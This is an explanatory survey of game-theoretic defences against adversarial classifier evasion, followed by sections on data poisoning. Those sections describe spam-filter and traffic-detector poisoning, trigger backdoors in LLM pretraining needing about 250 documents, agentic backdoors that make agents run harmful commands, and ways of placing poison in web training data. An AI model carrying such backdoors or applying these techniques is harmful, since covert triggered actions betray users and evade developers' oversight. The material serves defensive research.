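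*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies defenders who don't know what it costs attackers to manipulate their inputs. Earlier research on this problem often had the defender prepare for the worst case within some range of costs. The 2026 paper adds that the choice of classifier can change future costs by an amount the defender can't predict exactly. Lax oversight, for example, can lower the cost of cheating later. The defender therefore has to consider how a decision rule will affect the attacker's future options as well as the inputs that arrive next.

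## Randomised classifiers and inspection decisions

The filters in the previous section are deterministic, meaning they always give the same message the same label. An attacker who finds one disguise that works can therefore keep using it. A randomised classifier can give the same input different labels on different occasions, so even an attacker who knows exactly how it works can't be sure a particular attack will get through.

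### Attacks just below the threshold

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) uses the example of an attacker who guesses passwords on a server. The defender investigates any source that makes more than a certain number of login attempts per second. If the threshold is fixed at 10, the attacker can safely make 10 attempts per second. A lower threshold would slow the attacker down, but the defender would have to investigate more users who have forgotten their passwords.

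Suppose the defender sets the detection threshold at 10 attempts per second 70% of the time and at 5 otherwise. An undetected attacker gains 1 for each attempt per second, and a detected attacker loses 10. Making 10 attempts per second then yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, while making 5 always yields 5. The attacker therefore halves the rate, even though the defender uses the lower threshold, with its extra false alarms, only 30% of the time.

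Lisý and colleagues calculated the benefit of randomising the detection threshold for 34 performance curves from a real intrusion detection system. Each curve shows how many false alarms the defender must accept to catch a given share of attacks. If the defender announces the probability of each threshold in advance, randomising lowers the expected loss by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15% on average. In two cases they examined in detail, the attacker chose less than half the intensity that the best fixed threshold would have allowed.

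These savings depend on costs and gains the researchers assumed. The strategies may also be hard to accept in practice. In the detailed cases, about 13.5% of the time, the defender used a threshold that flags nearly 80% of harmless events.

### Choosing between two classifiers

A defender can also switch between classifiers that work differently. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) begins with an attacker who tries to copy the defender's classifier by observing how it labels inputs. If the defender's algorithm could learn the classifier efficiently, the attacker can run the same algorithm on the labels it observes, and the copy's error approaches zero with enough examples.

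Suppose the defender runs classifier 1 with probability *p* and classifier 2 otherwise, choosing again for each input, and the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The attacker does best by copying whichever classifier runs more often. This copy is wrong when the other classifier is running and the two disagree, so its error is Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half.

In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for a single input that gets past one of the classifiers. The attack always succeeds if that classifier is running. If the other one is running, it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. The overall success rates are:

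- attack on classifier 1: *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − *p*)Δ
- attack on classifier 2: (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − Δ) = 1 − *p*Δ

The attacker targets the classifier that runs more often, so the defender does best by running each classifier half the time. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 90% if the classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs (Δ = 0.2). Running classifier 1 with probability 0.7 would raise the attack's success rate to 94%.

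The classifiers' accuracy doesn't affect the best probabilities because the attacker picks an input that the targeted classifier gets wrong, so that classifier catches none of the attacks aimed at it. In the earlier game with two detectors, the best probabilities were 40% and 60% because each detector still caught some of the attacks it was worst at detecting.

But accuracy limits how much randomising can achieve. Two classifiers can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so Δ is at most the sum of their error rates. With error rates of 2% and 3%, a targeted attack succeeds at least 97.5% of the time in this model. Vorobeychik and Li note the odd implication that more accurate classifiers do worse under attack, but don't recommend using inaccurate ones. The formula also assumes that the classifiers disagree as often on inputs designed to fool one of them as on ordinary inputs, which may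 not be true.

An indiscriminate attack affects a broad class of inputs. In the simplest version, it causes errors on a share *f* of all inputs, whichever classifier is running. If the classifiers' ordinary error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, the defender's total error is

*f* + (1 − *f*)(*p*ε₁ + (1 − *p*)ε₂).

The defender's choice of *p* affects only the inputs that the attack leaves alone, so the defender should always use the more accurate classifier. With *f* at 30% and error rates of 4% and 2%, always using the better classifier gives a total error of 31.4%, while switching evenly gives 32.1%. Switching evenly can be better if attacks on the less accurate classifier affect far fewer inputs and the attacker always targets the classifier that runs more often, because it can then draw the attack towards the less accurate one.

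The two results differ mainly because Vorobeychik and Li assume that a targeted attack on one classifier may fail against the other, while an indiscriminate attack does equal damage to both. A mass spam campaign whose disguise fools only one of two filters would fit neither description well, and the defender might benefit from switching between the filters.

The targeted result also holds only if the attacker chooses one classifier to evade. An attacker who can find an input that both classifiers get wrong will succeed every time, however often each is used. Such inputs are easier to find when the classifiers are more alike. In an experiment with Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li trained two filters on separate halves of the features and switched between them evenly. This made them harder to copy when the filters had little training data, but the advantage shrank with more data because the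 two filters increasingly agreed.

### All possible classifiers at once

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender randomise over every possible classifier. A user is an attacker with probability *q* and otherwise an honest person whose behaviour follows a known distribution. An attacker who chooses behaviour *v* earns a reward R(*v*), and loses c_d if the defender flags it. The payoffs are:

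- attacker: R(*v*) − c_d × (1 if the defender flags *v*, otherwise 0)
- defender: −(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − *q*)/*q*) × c_fa × (share of honest users whom the defender flags)

Here c_fa is the cost of a false alarm, and (1 − *q*)/*q* is the number of honest users per attacker. As in the spam games, false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker, so the game is not zero-sum. Adding the defender's false-alarm cost to the attacker's payoff would make it zero-sum without changing the attacker's best choices, because the attacker can't influence that cost. The equilibrium strategies are therefore the same in both versions, and the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the attacker does.

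One example from Dritsoula and colleagues has 101 possible behaviours and therefore about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible classifiers, one for each way of dividing the behaviours into flagged and unflagged. They prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only 102 of these classifiers. Each of the 102 flags every behaviour that would earn an attacker at least a certain threshold amount.

The proof starts from the fact that only the probability of flagging each behaviour affects the payoffs. In equilibrium, this probability never falls as the attacker's reward rises, because otherwise the attacker could earn more at a lower risk. The defender can produce any such pattern by choosing randomly among thresholds. For example, to flag medium-reward behaviour 25% of the time and high-reward behaviour 50% of the time, the defender can set the threshold at "medium" in 25% of cases, at "high" in another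 25%, and flag nothing in the rest.

Take an advertising company that pays website owners for clicks, some of whom click on their own advertisements. A fraudster can do this at a low, medium or high rate and earns 1, 2 or 3. If the company detects the fraud, the fraudster keeps the money but loses future business worth 4. One owner in five is a fraudster, and a false alarm costs the company 2. Honest owners' sites have low click rates in 70% of cases, medium in 20% and high in 10%. The company's losses per fraudster are:

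| Company's rule | Fraudster's best rate | Fraudster's payoff | Cost of false alarms | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | high | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Flag high | medium | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Flag medium and high | low | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Flag everybody | high | −1 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Flag medium with probability 25%, high with probability 50% | any | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

If the company always flags high rates, the fraudster moves to the medium rate, just below the threshold. Randomising the threshold lowers the company's loss from 2.8 to 1.8. This works because each step up in click rate earns the fraudster 1 more but raises the risk of losing 4 by 25 percentage points, so the fraudster gains nothing by choosing a higher rate. In general, the defender picks each threshold in the range it uses with a probability equal to the increase in the attacker's reward at that point divided by c_d,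 the attacker's loss if caught.

The method of Dritsoula and colleagues finds the whole equilibrium by trying each reward level as a starting point and giving every higher threshold the probability from this formula. The remaining probability goes either to the threshold at the starting point or to flagging nobody. In the example, this produces six candidates, with losses from 1.8 to 3.8. Only one candidate has the lowest loss, so there is only one equilibrium. If several candidates tied for the lowest loss, each one and every mixture of them would be an equilibrium strategy for the defender.

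The fraudster chooses low, medium and high with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, which make the company indifferent between its thresholds. Among 100 owners, the medium group then contains 8 fraudsters and 16 honest owners, and the high group contains 4 fraudsters and 8 honest owners. A third of each group is fraudulent, so the expected gain from catching a fraudster, 4 × 1/3, equals the expected loss from flagging an honest owner, 2 × 2/3. The company therefore can't work out how often to flag each group from the share of fraud in it alone. It also has to consider how fraudsters would respond if it flagged that group less often.

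The model suits cases like this one, or malicious apps that earn money before anyone removes them. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit ordinary spam filtering, because a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. The proof that thresholds are enough also assumes the same detection penalty for every attack, but tax fines, for example, usually depend on the amount misreported. Both players must also know all the costs and the distribution of honest behaviour.

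### Separating the score from the decision to inspect

In many organisations, a classifier only raises alerts and people decide which ones to investigate. The classifier can estimate how likely an event is to be malicious, but it doesn't determine which alerts a limited number of investigators should check when attackers react to those choices.

Suppose a bank's fraud model raises 20 alerts of each of two types every day, and the bank can investigate 20 in total. A fraudster gains 3 from an undetected fraud of type 1 and 1 from an undetected fraud of type 2. If the bank always investigates all the type 1 alerts, the fraudster switches to type 2 and gains 1. If it investigates 15 random alerts of type 1 and 5 of type 2, the fraudster's expected gain is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 from the first type and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 from the second. The bank's random choice of alerts resembles the random allocation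 of guards in a Stackelberg security game.

Li and Vorobeychik's *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) turns this separation into a general method. The defender first uses learning to infer what attackers prefer, then solves a separate optimisation problem to set the probability of acting on each possible input. This second step allows random decisions and accounts for evasion and limits such as an inspection budget.

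The optimisation problem is a linear program. Computers can usually solve linear programs efficiently, but this one is far too large to write out because the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. The 2015 method therefore represents the decision rule as a weighted sum of a small number of parity functions, each of which depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain features are present. The method also starts with a few evasions instead of listing every possible one. It solves the problem for those, calculates the attacker's best response to the solution, adds that response to the list and repeats.

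*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018), a related paper by the same researchers on deterministic classifiers, explains how past attacks can reveal attackers' preferences. It treats each malicious input in the training data as the attacker's ideal, meaning what the attacker would send if there were no classifier. This is reasonable for attacks made before a filter existed, but once attackers have adapted to a filter, their inputs also reflect what they had to do to get past it.

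### Prioritising alerts

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models the investigation of alerts that build up over time as a zero-sum game. In each period, the defender sees how many alerts of each type are waiting and chooses which to investigate within a budget. The attacker has a separate budget for attacks and knows the defender's policy, all the waiting alerts and all past investigations, but not which alerts the defender will investigate next. The defender detects an attack by investigating at least one of the alerts that the attack raised.

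Neither side could list all its policies, so the researchers used a method called double oracle:

1. Start with a few policies for each player and compute the equilibrium of this small game.
2. Use reinforcement learning, a method that improves a policy by trial and error, to train a new policy for each player against the opponent's current mixture.
3. Add these policies to the game and solve it again, until neither player can improve noticeably.

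The process finished in fewer than 15 rounds in the experiments. The defender's policy caps the share of the budget spent on each alert type, depending on which alerts are waiting.

The researchers tested their policy with Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system that uses fixed signatures instead of a learned classifier. The network recordings came from only 10 desktop computers, so they multiplied the number of false alerts by 100 to represent a larger network. This gave an average of about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, while the defender could investigate 1,000 in one of the main settings. Their policy did 50% better than dividing the budget evenly between alert types, which in turn did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities. An attacker who knows those priorities can choose attacks that raise alerts the defender won't get round to investigating.

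A second test used a learned detector and about 285,000 card transactions, of which fewer than 500 were fraudulent. The policy usually did at least 25% better than the alternatives, which included the earlier game-theoretic methods GAIN and RIO. GAIN and RIO sometimes did worse than dividing the budget evenly, because they planned for one period at a time while the attacker adapted over several.

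RIO did 8% to 13% better, depending on the defender's budget, against an attacker who simply chose the most damaging frauds within their own budget. But when the defender had the larger budget, an attacker who planned carefully could make RIO's result nearly 18% worse. Wrong estimates of the attacker's budget mattered less. They worsened the new policy's result by about 5% in the Suricata test and less than 10% in the card test.

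The researchers used the same learning algorithm to train the defender and to simulate the strongest attacker, so a better search method might find attacks that this algorithm missed. They also left out attacks that raised no alerts, which no inspection policy can catch. These included one of the eight attack types in the Suricata data.

The policy also depends on how many false alerts of each type normally occur, which the defender estimates from past logs. An attacker could distort this estimate by setting off harmless alerts in advance. Tong and colleagues suggest estimation methods that resist such contamination, but their game doesn't model this tampering. A defender could also randomise how strictly to filter suspicious training data, which is a different game from deciding which alerts to inspect.

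### What the defender can safely disclose

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what a defender loses by revealing whether an image classifier has protection against manipulated images. Their attacker can't access the classifier, so they develop manipulated images on a substitute model, hoping these will also fool the real one. The defender chooses between a protected and an unprotected classifier, and the attacker makes the same choice for the substitute.

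The researchers tested nine attacks across 181 models on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of images that the defender's classifier gets wrong. For an attack called VNI-FGSM, the average payoffs were:

| Attacker's substitute | CIFAR-10: unprotected classifier | CIFAR-10: protected classifier | ImageNet: unprotected classifier | ImageNet: protected classifier |
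|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Protected | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the protected classifier makes fewer errors whichever substitute the attacker uses. The defender should therefore always use it, and disclosing this does no harm because the attacker can work it out anyway. On ImageNet, the attacker does better by matching the defender's choice, so the defender's best strategy is to choose at random, using the protected classifier 78.47% of the time. This limits errors to 36.07%. If the defender has to pick one classifier and reveal it, the protected one is still the best choice, but errors rise by 0.34 percentage points to 36.41%.

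Disclosure increased the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection. The increases ranged from 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points, and the largest was for an attack called AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, disclosure increased the error rate by 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet and had no effect on CIFAR-10.

These are the defender's losses from revealing which classifier is in use, because Fenaux and colleagues don't let the open defender commit to a random choice. The game is zero-sum, so by Conitzer's result described earlier, a defender on ImageNet could announce the probability of using each classifier and still limit errors to 36.07%, provided the attacker couldn't tell which one was running. Tong and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows the inspection policy but not the next inspection.

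Announcing the probabilities can help the defender when the game is not zero-sum, as in Conitzer's example. In the threshold game of Lisý and colleagues, randomising saved an average of 15% when the defender committed to the probabilities first, but only 9% when both players chose at the same time. The announcement gives the attacker a reason to settle for a weaker attack.

Secrecy helps the defender much more when the attacker wrongly assumes that the classifier is unprotected. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who uses VNI-FGSM and makes this mistake causes errors on 15.68% of images, compared with 29.47% for one who correctly assumes that the classifier is protected. The defender loses this benefit of nearly 14 percentage points once the attacker realises that a sensible defender would use protection, even if the defender never discloses it.

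## How altered training data misleads a classifier

In the games so far, the defender learned from clean data. An attacker who poisons the training data distorts what the defender learns about ordinary mail or traffic. Huang and colleagues describe two cases in detail, a spam filter and a network traffic detector, and in both the learning algorithm works as its designers intended.

### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

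The spam filter SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, and high scores suggest spam. Leaving out a correction for rare words, the score is

*s*/(*s* + *h*),

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. The word scores used earlier compared the same two shares with a logarithm, so a score of 0.5 here corresponds to 0 there. SpamBayes combines the scores of all the words in a message and labels it spam, legitimate or unsure.

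In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain a huge list of words. The emails are obvious spam, and the defender correctly labels them as spam and trains on them. As a result, every word on the list has now appeared in more spam than before.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the attacker adds 100 messages that each contain every word. The added messages make up just under 1% of the enlarged training set.

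| Word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0, then 100 | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Common | 20, then 120 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

For the rare word, *s* rises to 100/5,100, or 1.96%, while *h* is 2/5,000, or 0.04%, so the score is 1.96/(1.96 + 0.04) = 0.98. For the common word, *s* rises to 2.35% and *h* is 8%, so the score is 2.35/10.35 = 0.23. The real filter moves the scores of words that appear in few training messages towards the middle, so the rare word's score would not start at exactly 0. This adjustment gives little protection after the attack, because the word has by then appeared in 102 messages.

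Common words still count as evidence that a message is legitimate. Legitimate messages end up in the spam folder because of their rarer words, such as surnames, product names and technical terms. The rarest words are the easiest for an attacker to turn into signs of spam, but each appears in few future messages.

Huang and colleagues report experiments that also used 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. They compared attacks using word lists from a spelling dictionary and from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, with an ideal attack that covers every word. In the original 2008 study, Nelson and colleagues reported that a Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages. Most people would turn off a filter with that error rate, which is what a spammer wants.

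A focused attack uses the same mechanism to block a particular email, such as a competitor's reply to a customer. The attacker guesses some of the words the email will contain and sends spam that includes them. In the experiments, the attacker guessed each word correctly half the time, and a small share of attack messages was still enough to block many of the targeted emails.

### Teaching a traffic detector to accept an attack

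Denial-of-service attacks flood a target with traffic. Internet providers can look for them by learning how traffic normally varies across the whole network. Huang and colleagues studied a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which traffic varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them. It learns from unlabeled traffic, which the method assumes contains no attacks.

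Suppose a detector monitors two network flows whose volumes vary independently, flow A with a variance of 100 and flow B with a variance of 25. The detector treats variation in the higher-variance flow as normal and measures only unusual volumes in the other. It therefore ignores variation in A, and a flood that adds 30 to B triggers an alarm set at 20. Now suppose that during the training period the attacker sends extra traffic along B, in random amounts with a variance of 100. B's variance rises to 125, so the retrained detector ignores variation in B instead, and a flood of 30 along B no longer counts toward the alarm.

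The real detector watches many links and keeps several directions, so extra traffic turns those directions only part of the way towards the attacker's target flow. A sudden burst might also attract attention, so the attacker can start small and add slightly more each week, as each retrained detector accepts a little more than the last. Huang and colleagues call this "boiling frog" poisoning and tested weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 15% a week the extra traffic quadruples in ten weeks, while at 1% it grows by only about a tenth. At 5% or 15%, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

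Poisoning can also make a detector too specific. One component of Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer worms, found the features shared by all samples of a worm and blocked traffic that contained all of those features. Newsome and colleagues added irrelevant features to the early samples. The learned signature then required those features, so later copies of the worm that lacked them could get through.

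### A game in which the attacker leads

In each of these attacks, the attacker predicts how the learner will respond to altered data and chooses the data accordingly. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write this as a bilevel problem:

choose *D*ₚ to maximise L(*D*ᵥ, *w*\*), where *w*\* minimises L(*D* ∪ *D*ₚ, *w*).

Here *D* is the clean training set, *D*ₚ is the set of poisoned examples, *w* stands for the classifier's parameters and L is the loss. *D*ᵥ is a separate set of clean examples that represents the inputs the classifier will receive later. The poisoning budget ε limits the number of poisoned examples to ε times the number of clean training examples.

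Here the attacker leads, unlike in the Stackelberg spam filters, where the defender led, and the learner follows by fitting whatever data arrive. This is compatible with the four-step game of Huang and colleagues because, once the defender has chosen the learning algorithm, it fits the data automatically, in a way the attacker can calculate. Lu and colleagues consider either order realistic, depending on how aware the defender is of the threat, and found that the order significantly affects the results.

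To find the best poisoned data, the attacker needs to know how changing a poisoned example changes the fitted classifier. Suppose a filter measures one number per message and sets its threshold halfway between the spam average and the legitimate average. The training set has 99 legitimate messages, and the attacker adds one more with the value *x*. Raising *x* by 20 raises the legitimate average by 0.2 and the threshold by 0.1. If each 0.1 rise in the threshold lets through another 1% of spam, the attacker can calculate that each increase of 20 in *x* does the same.

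The calculation is much harder for a neural network, because there is no simple formula for how its many parameters respond. One shortcut is to give both players the same loss on the combined training set, which makes the game zero-sum. The attacker can then do well by adding examples that are hard to fit, even if they barely affect how the classifier treats real inputs. The zero-sum assumption was pessimistic in the spam games, but here it can make the attacker look weaker than it is.

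Models of this game also differ in how much of the data the attacker can change. Liu and Chawla (2009) let the attacker alter the whole training set before the learner fits a linear classifier to it. They searched for good alterations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates candidate solutions and keeps the best. Their model could describe a case where all spam changes and the filter retrains on the new spam. It is less suitable for an outsider who can only add some messages to a large training set.

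Mei and Zhu (2015) analyzed poisoning as a form of machine teaching, the study of which examples a teacher should choose so that a known learner arrives at a particular rule. For example, a teacher may want the learner to place a cut-off between 0 and 1 at 0.5. A negative example at 0.49 and a positive one at 0.51 are enough to bring it within 0.01 of that target, while random examples would narrow the range slowly. A poisoner is a teacher who wants the learner to arrive at a wrong rule, and who balances the harm that rule does against the effort of changing the original data. When the learner's problem is convex, Mei and Zhu replace it with the equations that its solution must satisfy. This combines the attacker's and learner's nested problems into one that standard methods can handle.

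Lu and colleagues leave the clean data intact and let the attacker add only a small share of examples. Their attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, but not the test data. Most earlier attacks built poisoned examples one at a time, which takes too long for large datasets, so Lu and colleagues train a second neural network to produce tens of thousands at once. Their attack ran at least ten times as fast as earlier ones and did significantly more damage.

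### Why hidden triggers need less data than general damage

An attacker might want the classifier to get one particular input wrong, every input that contains a hidden trigger, or as many inputs as possible. Lu and colleagues chose the third goal because earlier attacks of that type had worked best on convex models and were much less effective on neural networks. Simple attacks, such as giving some training examples the wrong labels, often failed. Part of the reason is that the calculation described above is difficult.

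More clean data also protects a classifier better against general damage than against a hidden trigger. In the word-score example, suppose the defender has ten times as much clean mail, 50,000 messages of each type, and the attacker still adds only 100. Before the attack, the common word appears in 4,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages.

| Word | Score after attack, 10,000 clean messages | Score after attack, 100,000 clean messages |
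|---|---|---|
| Common word (0.05 before the attack) | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Invented word that no clean message contains | 1 | 1 |

The extra clean mail almost cancels the attack on the common word, but it doesn't affect the attack on the invented word because none of that mail contains the word. Neural networks do much more than count words, but they too can learn an exception for a trigger without losing anything they learned from clean examples. To cause errors everywhere, a few poisoned examples have to outweigh many clean ones. An attack on a single input is between these two in difficulty, since only the clean examples that resemble that input counteract it.

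In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how corrupted training text affects the overall quality of language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text. They trained models with different shares of corrupted text and compared each one with a clean model of the same size, trained the same way. They used a larger share of corrupted text than studies of hidden triggers do, because they wanted to see an overall loss of quality.

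Halder and colleagues prove that if the training problem changes smoothly with the share of poisoned data, and the clean model sits at a well-behaved optimum, the damage generally grows with the square of that share. Cutting the share tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. In their language models, however, the damage was roughly proportional to the share raised to a non-integer power that changed with model size and training length.

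This can happen in a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. In one version, damage grows as the amount of poison raised to the power 0.6 when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters, and to the power of about 1.33 when data are plentiful. Cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage to about a quarter when data are scarce and about a twentieth when they are plentiful. Small amounts of poison can therefore do more general harm than the square rule predicts, but it is still a hypothesis that the regression model's results carry over to real language models.

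### The number of documents needed to poison a language model

If clean data never contradict a trigger, an attacker should need about the same number of poisoned examples however large the clean set is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of mostly public text. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, which would be an unrealistic number of documents for a large model.

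The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

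The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the text that a model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

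For this kind of attack, the poisoning budget should therefore be measured in documents, and collecting more clean text does not reduce the threat. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, and also in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

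In the main experiment, the researchers tested one simple behaviour straight after pretraining. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to much larger models is an extrapolation.

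*SilentCall* (2026) supports the conclusion that the number of poisoned examples matters in fine-tuning, though with a higher threshold. Its 161 training runs were meant to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to misuse software tools when a trigger appeared. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. However, the amount of harmless data varied only fourfold, a much weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range Souly and colleagues used.

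In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives all later training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. It was either a rare string of symbols or a kind of ordinary text that a user's request might contain. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

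| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training did not remove the behaviour, and larger models retained more of it. The agents almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they performed about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

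But a poisoning rate of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. The near-constant 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour in a freshly pretrained model, and an attacker who wants reliable control of a finished agent may need far more documents.

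### Getting poisoned text into the training data

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training set, but a real attacker has to get it there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that outsiders could do this with datasets then in use. Some large image datasets consisted of web addresses instead of images, so whoever bought an expired address controlled what later users would download from it. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of one of these datasets for about $60. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text through edits.

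Wikipedia is a very small part of the text in modern training sets, most of which comes from general web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a comment ends up in the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the web pages they sampled had a comment section.
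- 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages survived the conversion to plain text.
- 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters of an open training dataset.

The result is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they ran no tests on live websites, and the 0.13% figure may be too high if many sites block automated comments. They also found that text in online advertisements is unlikely to reach training data, because the usual crawlers save a page before its advertisements load.

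They then trained models on poisoned text that favoured one company over a competitor and contained no trigger. With 0.1% poison, the preference for the favoured company rose by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). After fine-tuning on clean data, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models retained more of the poisoned behaviour. The trigger may explain the difference, because fine-tuning on clean data can correct a general preference but doesn't change a behaviour that the clean data never triggers. Neither study tested this explanation.

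### The poisoning campaigns of 2026

Poison Fountain, a project that became public in early January 2026, asks website owners to feed bad data to the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. It supplies an endless stream of generated text and computer code that looks normal but contains errors. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the project's anonymous members want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity.

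Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of these documents by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them. They also looked for the output in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training datasets draw from. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from an address run by the project's developer. It also stored several hundred pages from two "tarpits", tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages, mainly to waste their time.

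Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents and found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes in FineWeb, a training dataset that anyone can download. The version of FineWeb they searched was too old to contain anything from Poison Fountain. Commercial AI companies don't publish the data they collect, so its contents are unknown.

More of the output could get through if more websites took part. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the public cleaning process of one code dataset, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, where programmers share their work. Such processes check a document's format, not whether it is correct. For ordinary text, the share that passed ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the dataset.

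Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this material, so their study shows that some of it reached an archive and a dataset, but not that it changed how any model behaves. The 14 stored documents are not comparable to the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, because those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's documents contain many unrelated errors and are meant to make models worse in general, a kind of damage that clean data dilute.

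Other reported successes involve AI systems that search the web. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members post falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the group's false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours.

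Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, because a day is too short for a company to train and release a new model. The DuckDuckGo error probably arose the same way, since search summaries draw on pages the system looks up when someone asks a question. A company can correct such an error by removing the page from its search results. But if a model learned a falsehood in pretraining, removing the source page doesn't change the model, and the company may have to retrain it.

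## Games between a poisoner and a defender who filters the data

A defender who suspects poisoning can remove suspicious examples before training. A stricter filter catches more of the poison but also discards more good data. The right strictness depends on how much poison there is and what it looks like, which the defender usually doesn't know.

*TraceGuard* (2026) includes a test on image-and-text data in which 20% of the examples were poisoned. Without a filter, the attack worked 99.2% of the time. Removing a fixed 5% of the data lowered that only to 97.6%, because most of the poison remained. A filter that adjusted how much it removed took out 20.07% of the data, including all the poison, and the success rate fell to 4%. But a defender who always removed 20% would discard at least 19% of the data unnecessarily when only 1% was poisoned.

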